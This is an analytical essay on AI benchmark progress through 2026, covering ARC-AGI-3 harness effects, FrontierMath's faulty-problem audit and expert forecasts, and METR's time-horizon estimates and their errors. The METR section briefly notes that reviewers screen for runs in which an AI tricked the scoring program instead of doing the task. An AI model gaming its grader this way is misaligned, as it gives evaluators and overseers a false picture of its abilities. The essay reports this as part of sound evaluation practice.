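| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
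| By June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 1.5 |

Scores barely rose in percentage points until July, but the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% was as large in log-odds as a rise from 30% to about 56%. No later step in the table was more than about one and a half times as large in log-odds. A forecaster who had plotted log-odds in June would have had good reason to expect further gains.

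How much we can conclude from the climb is debatable. Its smoothness is partly luck, because scores in this range depend on a handful of solved levels, and the test conditions also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to write notes for its next turn. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether Claude models had access to memory features that ARC Prize's set-up denied to OpenAI's models.

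### What the harness did

Sol's 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI's engineers, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

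OpenAI changed both settings so that the reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. In one game, Sol had finished the first level before the change and finished all six after it.

Chollet accepted most of the argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings open to every customer fair, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways (costs to the nearest $100):

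| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Standard harness: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,100 | 98.6% | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,300 | 98.4% | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,700 | 99.9% | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,100 | 98.4% | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,200 | 98.0% | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,800 | 96.7% | $23,500 |

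With the adapter, effort hardly affects the score. The scores span only 3.2 points, and each of the 55 games counts for 1.8, so the order of the scores is probably noise.

In the standard harness, more effort mostly brought a higher score, and from medium effort upwards it also cost less. The cost probably fell because a model that reasons more needs fewer turns, and each turn adds the cost of processing the situation again. ARC Prize doesn't explain why the model scored higher with no effort than with low effort. With hidden reasoning switched off, the model may reason in its visible reply instead, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, its reasoning would be hidden and then lost. The adapter scores fit this guess, because the adapter keeps the reasoning in both cases and low effort scores slightly higher there.

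OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% figure. Many reports then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage did this too. The new model scored much higher than Sol in either set-up. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With retained reasoning for both models, it rose from 38.3% to about 99%, even though Sol's score was on the easier public games.

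The standard harness is fairer for ranking models from different companies, since all of them face the same interface. ARC Prize prefers it, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers also kept their memories between moves.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, it found that frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The models still cost far more than people. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

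Harnesses had shown even earlier how much the models could do with help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. They reached 99% in July with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They used the easier public games and reran weak games with a second model, keeping the better score. Both choices helped the result, but Opus 4.8 on its own had an official score of only 1.5% on the harder set.

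ARC Prize distrusts such results because people supply the strategy. In one early trial, a harness from Duke University lifted Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. By September, though, Astra was coming up with much of the strategy that engineers had built into the software in July. In the standard harness, its notes recorded positions, rules and planned moves in a compact symbolic notation of its own.

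### The flat-line argument

In April 2025, shortly after ARC-AGI-2 came out, sceptics of early AGI dates cited its near-zero scores as evidence. They said GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would all score 0.0%, so a chart of progress on the test would be mostly flat. Only the newest reasoning models scored above zero, and those stayed below 5%. The sceptics argued that if years of better chatbots had brought no improvement on puzzles that ordinary people can solve, the rapid progress on other tests must be in something other than general intelligence.

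Critics answered at the time that the reasoning models' results were the ones to watch. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.8% and o3 about 4%, so scores had more than quadrupled in roughly a year. One critic suggested that they might jump to very high levels within one or two generations of models. The sceptics replied that anything grows quickly from a tiny base, and that a rising score on a puzzle game might mean no more than AlphaGo's rising rating at Go.

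The critics were right about the line on the chart. Fourteen months later, the best score was 89.2%. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2, but both scored zero because both were below the test's range. A chart of those scores therefore couldn't show how fast models were improving.

The AlphaGo comparison still holds, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Suppose a sceptic in April 2025 had put the chance of a score above 85% by mid-2026 at 20% if AGI was near and 5% if it was far off. Seeing such a score should then quadruple the odds that AGI is near. Failure to reach it would have hardly changed them, multiplying them by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. A sceptic who thinks the high score is no evidence about whether AGI is near must give it the same chance in both cases, which means the low scores were no evidence either.

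The same thing happened with ARC-AGI-3, only faster. The launch post described a gap between AI that follows instructions and AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026) described how people figure out a new app by poking at it, then said, "Turns out AI can't do that. At all." The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that ARC Prize had studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and traced their failures to three such errors. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores might be a "fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memory.

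Memory was part of the problem. But Opus 4.6 failed some games even with a good harness, so the March models probably did lack something. The sceptical reading was wrong that current methods couldn't provide it. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which earlier models had too.

It is less clear whether the new ability extends beyond games. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, which is the same score as the model it replaced. The 55-point jump on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came with no change on that index. This is good evidence for the narrow-skill reading, as are the low scores AI systems still get on long, messy professional work.

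### Did ARC Prize move the goal?

After Astra, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation pointed to the limits of its own games, which have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. This could look like an excuse to people who had seen AI systems beat two earlier versions of the benchmark. In 2025, some forecasters had already accused Chollet of moving the goalposts.

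ARC Prize can consistently treat passing its games as necessary but not sufficient for AGI, because it defines AGI as covering every skill a human can acquire. No set of 55 games could show that a system meets this definition, though failing games that untrained people can solve would show that it doesn't. ARC Prize also says a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where no model has reached full marks.

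Its presentation is harder to defend. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says the official leaderboard should help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". A test that can only rule AGI out is poorly suited to that purpose. The 0.5% score showed that models had not reached that level, but now that they score 99.9%, the test provides almost no information about how close they are.

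### Results since September, and a fourth version

By 10 November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97% on ARC Prize's results page, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% a week later. The page doesn't show which harness produced each score, and scores still differ widely between harnesses. Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8% in the standard harness, but Argon reaches 97.5% with an adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

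Not all smaller models do well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3, but it seems to test something that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't.

Open systems are catching up too. The annual competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track in December with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The system learned each game only by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder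 attributes its performance to many small design and training choices, none decisive on its own.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. The foundation had pointed to this gap before Astra. Its April report said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were well out of reach, and ARC Prize (2025) had said that AGI still needed new ideas.

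The gap will need a careful definition. AI has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a result ARC Prize attributes to its ability to work exhaustively through problems that people have already formalised. A test of invention may also lose the feature that made the earlier versions informative, which is that ordinary people could pass them without training. Most people never produce a paradigm-shifting idea, so if ARC-AGI-4 requires one, a low score could distinguish AI from a few exceptional inventors but not from the general public.

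## FrontierMath: forecasts of a score checked against the result

Untrained people can solve the ARC-AGI games, but very few people can solve the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in late 2024. In 2025, hundreds of forecasters predicted what score AI would reach on FrontierMath and by when, and most expected progress to take years longer than it did.

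### How the test works

More than 70 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). The full set had 350 problems, all but 12 of them secret. Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems. A quarter of these were at the level of a strong undergraduate or olympiad contestant, half needed graduate-level knowledge, and a quarter needed a specialist. Tier 4, added in 2025, had 50 problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's view that AI might fail to solve some of the Tier 4 problems "for decades".

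A model answers by submitting a short Python program that returns a number or a formula. A correct final answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero (Our World in Data, 2026). A blind guess has less than a 1% chance of being correct because most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions.

The computer checks only the answer, so a model can score without proving anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

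OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of it, which caused a dispute when outsiders found out. Epoch AI and OpenAI replied that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. When GPT-5.4 came out, OpenAI held all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI held than on the others (52% against 42%), but lower on the Tier 4 problems OpenAI held than on those it did not (25% against 55%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Better evidence against cheating came in June 2026, when a model from Anthropic, which had no such access, took the top spot.

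### From 2% to 94%, on two versions of the test

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The finished audit found errors in 42%, compared with the 7% Epoch AI had estimated at launch. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, removed 12 and released a second version on 12 June, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

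The table shows the best scores on Tiers 1 to 3, where 128 of the 300 original problems had errors. If no model could score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%. The last column rescales the old scores to that ceiling before converting them to log-odds.

| Date | Model | Version | Score | Log-odds | Log-odds, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Best before OpenAI's o3 | Old | 2.0% | −3.9 | −3.3 |
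| April 2025 | o4-mini | Old | 19% | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Old | 29% | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| End of 2025 | Best model | Old | 40.7% | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Old | 50% | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| September 2026 | Best model | Corrected | 94% | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The published scores jump by 37 points between early 2026 and June. The rescaled column has no such jump, so the correction may account for most of the increase. The rescaling is a worst case, since models could probably get some faulty problems right. But Epoch AI confirmed in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that scores on the corrected version were higher "across the board".

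The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how many problems the models could solve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reported that GPT-5, run 32 times on the problems, solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, the models together had solved 57% at least once. Epoch AI guessed that further runs would not take this above 70%. It then allowed 10% for errors, which it considered a cautious figure, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were beyond current models.

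With the true error rate, little or nothing of that 20% would remain. In the worst case, the ceiling would be 57%, the share that models had already solved, so they would have solved practically every sound problem at least once. That is probably too neat to be true. Still, anyone who took the unsolved problems as a sign of a missing ability would have been relying largely on flawed problems.

Epoch AI had suggested interpreting future gains on problems that some model had already solved as greater reliability, and solutions to new problems as greater capability. Much of the later rise to 94% could come from greater reliability.

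### The forecasts

The largest set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In 2025 it asked all three groups for the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 at three dates, telling them that the record stood at 19%. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report these answers:

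| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, median | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Experts, median | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Experts, middle half | 27–38% | 41–70% | 60–90% |

Superforecasters gave answers close to the experts'. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, higher than at least three quarters of the experts had predicted. Panel members also gave the score they thought had only a 25% chance of being beaten. The median expert's answer for the end of 2030 was 93%, and the actual score had reached 94% by September 2026.

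Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked his own record in October 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The first date may be a slip, because LEAP didn't ask about 2026, and 32% for that year would have been lower than most experts' forecasts, though Todd says he was more bullish than most. If he meant the end of 2025, his forecast was about 8 points too low instead of more than 60. Either way, the score had nearly reached his 2030 forecast four years early.

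One group, the 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, got it right with a median forecast of 40% for the end of that year. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They may also have been lucky that the survey gave the record as 24%, which was OpenAI's own figure for o3. OpenAI had used a different set of problems and possibly more computing, and Epoch AI's own best result four months later was only 19%.

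In its review of the survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher FrontierMath scores than the others did, but were about as accurate across the survey as a whole. Epoch AI also points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

### Why most forecasts were too low

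Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He thought about the percentages too linearly, which made him underrate early rises such as 2% to 4%. He also doubted that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The second reason seems much more important for the LEAP experts, because a straight-line extrapolation would have been more accurate than their forecasts. The record had risen from 1% to 19% in about ten months. At that pace, it would have reached 34% by the end of 2025 and 77% by the end of 2027, while the median expert forecast 31% and 55%. Experts expected progress to slow even in percentage points, to 12 points a year in 2026 and 2027 and fewer than 7 points a year after that.

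Their written reasons fit this. Some forecasters who predicted low scores thought mathematical training data would run short, and others thought language models were the wrong kind of system. One mathematician was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". Another common argument was that the fastest progress was over and AI was nearing the flat top of the S-curve. But if an S-curve ends at 100%, its steepest part is still ahead at 19%, so the argument works only if the ceiling is much lower. The test did have a much lower ceiling, but the forecasters could not have known about it, and it was unrelated to the limits of AI.

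### Would log-odds have done better?

Suppose that at the end of 2025 a forecaster had looked at the rise since mid-April, eight and a half months earlier, and assumed that the next eight and a half months would bring the same rise again. The forecast for September 2026 depends on the scale, and on how many problems the forecaster took to be faulty and impossible to score on:

| What repeats | Forecast for September 2026 |
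|---|---|
| The rise in percentage points | 62% |
| The rise in log-odds | 67% |
| The rise in log-odds, with a third of problems faulty | 86% |
| The rise in log-odds, with 43% of problems faulty | 92% |
| *Actual score* | *94%* |

Switching to log-odds improves the forecast by only 5 points. The S-curve is nearly straight in the middle, so the two scales give similar answers there. Allowing for the faulty problems improves it by up to 25 points. Nobody could have done this in December 2025, because Epoch AI hadn't found most of the errors yet. (The rise in 2025 is also slightly too large, because Epoch AI gave models ten times as much room to think from November. That change had raised GPT-5's score from 25% to 29%.)

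Extrapolating in log-odds can also mislead when a method changes suddenly. The first models that reasoned at length before answering arrived between the 1% score and the 19% score. A forecaster who extended that rise in log-odds would have predicted 77% for the end of 2025, almost twice the actual score. The starting score was also very uncertain, since 1% of 290 problems is about three problems.

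A mixture of easy and hard problems causes a different error. Imagine a model that solves 99% of Tier 1, half of Tier 2 and 1% of Tier 3, for a total of 50%. If its log-odds of solving each problem then rise by 1, its total reaches 62%, but the log-odds of that total rise by only 0.5. Nearly all the gain comes from Tier 2, because the model has almost nothing left to gain in Tier 1 and is still near zero in Tier 3.

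Tier 4, which the LEAP forecasts leave out, shows how much the tiers can differ. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3 but 19% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%. In May 2026, a Google system for mathematicians solved 23 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with no limit on computing. A month later, on the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, so problems that are much harder for people were no longer harder for the model. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it missed one of the 41 private problems that remain. Tier 4 had lasted little more than a year, although its problems might have lasted for decades.

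### From known answers to open problems

The author of each FrontierMath problem already knows its answer. Mathematicians care more about questions nobody has answered. The most famous are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Before 2026, people had solved one of them.

Forecasters expected a wide gap between the two kinds of problem. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. The LEAP experts, who expected 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, gave only a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by that year. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they gave 10% for 2027. Some of this caution was due to the prize rules, which require the institute to wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Todd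 gave 7% for the end of 2027. As late as June 2026, the median on a small Metaculus (2024) question was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

In September 2026, AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. By early December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been solved within six months, more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong. The analysis ranks problems by how often papers mention them, which measures fame better than difficulty, but a jump of this size doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

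FrontierMath had real criterion validity within mathematics, because results on open research problems improved as scores rose. When GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3, it solved nothing on Epoch AI's separate list of open problems. The first AI solution on that list came later, for a 2019 conjecture that one of the two people who posed it had rated "moderately interesting", according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The wave of famous results began at about the time scores passed 87%. But nobody could have worked out from the score alone how wide the gap was between solving the benchmark's problems and solving open ones. Todd admits he was wrong to expect that FrontierMath would take longer to saturate and that the step from hard problems with known answers to new insights would be larger.

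A newer test seems to show that the gap remains. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) asked five AI systems to settle 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The systems had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

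The 3% figure is less discouraging than it looks. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved some of the others, so scores would start near zero however good the systems were. The test's budget is also tiny compared with what a laboratory can spend on a famous conjecture. Scores on Tiers 1 to 3 were slightly below 3% at the end of 2024 and have since risen, so a score this low need not indicate a lasting barrier.

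### Is mathematics a special case?

Those who think so argue that answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. A developer can give a model a problem, let it try thousands of times, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. Lean makes this possible for whole proofs. Ideas in most other fields can't be tested as quickly or easily. A biologist may wait months for the result of an experiment, and a manager may never find out whether a different plan would have worked better. On this view, AI has become superb at mathematics for reasons that don't apply to most of what people do. Epoch AI makes a similar point about benchmarks for AI research, whose tasks tend to be "clean" and give fast feedback, unlike real projects with millions of lines of code.

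The opposing argument is that solving an open problem takes much more than checking. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but it can't determine which definitions to invent or which approach is worth a week of work. Many LEAP forecasters made this point in 2025 as a reason to expect failure. They said that Millennium problems require "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one expert wrote that current AI could apply known techniques but seemed incapable of mathematics this creative. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics that July, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. The systems then did what these critics had said would require an ability they lacked. The December analysis also found no sign that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which it could do by searching through many cases. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results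 on the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade.

This is strong evidence against the view that language models can't produce new mathematical ideas. It is much weaker evidence against the view that mathematics is a special case, because some people who held that view predicted the success. Some LEAP experts with high forecasts were optimistic partly because mathematical answers are "typically verifiable allowing for easy rewards". People who expected rapid progress in mathematics for this reason, and slow progress elsewhere, have been right about mathematics so far, but so have people who expected AI to become a good researcher in general.

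## METR's time horizon: turning success rates into task length

A percentage score on FrontierMath applies only to FrontierMath. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports results in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The scale has no maximum, so there is no perfect score to mistake for general intelligence, and it can compare models of very different strength. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-2 at about two seconds and GPT-5 at about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long.

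The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long an AI can work alone. When AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

### From timed experts to a curve

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) with 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores every attempt. The easiest, such as answering a factual question about a programming language's syntax, take a person seconds. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that speeds up a tool for testing trading strategies. One of the hardest, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip.

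First, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Because these people have never seen the project before, a two-hour task is what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

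*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. METR has human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

Next, each AI attempts each task about six to eight times. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, p, to the task's human time, t:

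p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

This is the Rasch curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, plus a slope β that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its group's size to keep groups of similar tasks from dominating the fit. A group of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

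### The horizon at other success rates

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Take h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.099, and 0.099 times 12 hours is about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives these results:

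| Success rate | Human time of the task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 20 seconds |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 40% | 24 hours |
| 20% | 121 hours |

The two ends of the table are the least reliable. The suite has no task longer than about 30 hours, so the 121-hour figure is an extrapolation.

The 99% figure has a different problem, since the suite has plenty of very short tasks. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve can fit these failures only by becoming shallower everywhere. In a March 2026 note, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its performance in the altered data was strictly better.

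Those two altered figures imply a slope of about 0.95, which gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly 12 times the original 20 seconds. This is still too low, because a system that never fails a task under 15 minutes has a 99% horizon of at least 15 minutes. The 99% horizon calculated from the formula therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on what the model can do.

METR says that collecting better data for this range would take many more tasks, and that the result would be very sensitive to broken ones. If 2% of the tasks had faulty scoring, no system could reach 99%, and every system's 99% horizon would appear to be zero.

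### What 50% means

An AI with a 50% success rate typically solves some tasks every time, fails others every time, and has mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found about a third of tasks in each group when it looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's actual pattern of successes and failures, repeated attempts can't solve more than about two thirds. But a user who learns which kinds of task the model can handle will get much better than 50% reliability on those.

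The pattern also shows that human time captures only part of what makes a task hard for an AI, since something other than length separates the third of tasks that GPT-5 always solves from the third it never solves. Like any total score, the horizon doesn't show which tasks are in each group.

### A trend that sped up

The horizon became famous because of its growth. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Later models grew faster, by an amount that depends on the starting date and the task set:

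| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The "since 2019" figure for the expanded tasks uses the original estimates for models before 2023, which METR did not retest.)

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold, so a forecast depends heavily on which row it uses. Part of the difference between the columns comes from the tasks. On the expanded set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The trend line became steeper because the early estimates fell and the later ones rose, even though the models were the same.

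Some forecasters use METR's time horizon to predict AI progress. The AI Futures Project uses it to estimate when AI will be able to take over coding, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which is critical of the measure, quotes the group calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had earlier seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by that date, based on much larger training runs. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, so he concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate but had involved no very large jumps.

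Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post by another forecaster, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. The forecaster took this rate to suggest a median of three years to AGI, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing.

The evidence for the trend is stronger than the inference from it to AGI. Someone has to choose the task length at which an AI counts as general, and the data don't determine it. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do all eight-hour jobs. Its tasks come from a few technical fields and need little background knowledge, and AI does worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ in length. This makes the growth harder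 to explain as a peculiarity of software, which supports reading it as progress toward general intelligence.

### How wrong could a horizon be?

METR's March 2026 note lists the main sources of error. The table gives their effects on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, which METR's standard method puts at 11 hours 59 minutes:

| Source of error | Effect on Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours |
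| Shape of the curve | Other reasonable curves lower it by up to about a third |
| Public tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes without them, a fall of 40% |
| Noisy human times | 7 hours 38 minutes after one correction, a fall of 36% |

METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly affect the result. The confidence interval allows for this because METR computes it by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and runs and refitting the curve, but it can't allow for the possibility that the whole suite is unlike other software work.

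The shape of the curve comes second. METR tried about ten alternative curves on Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5. One alternative gives every AI the same slope, so only the horizon varies. It predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any other curve METR tried, and it gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also found it more accurate than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. The standard figure of 12 hours is therefore probably too high.

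About 15% of the tasks are public, so they may have contaminated models' training data. Removing them hardly changes most models' 50% horizons, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. Four machine-learning research tasks account for nearly all of this drop. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems generally. The drop therefore looks less like contamination than another example of the first problem, that a few tasks can move the estimate by hours.

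METR is least sure about the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that number, and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% for leading models in general.

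These corrections overlap, so adding them up would be wrong. Applying the noise correction to the private tasks alone gives 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of METR's interval.

An error this large moves a forecast date less than one might expect. If horizons double every 131 days, the difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is about five months of progress. The full interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is nearly 16 months.

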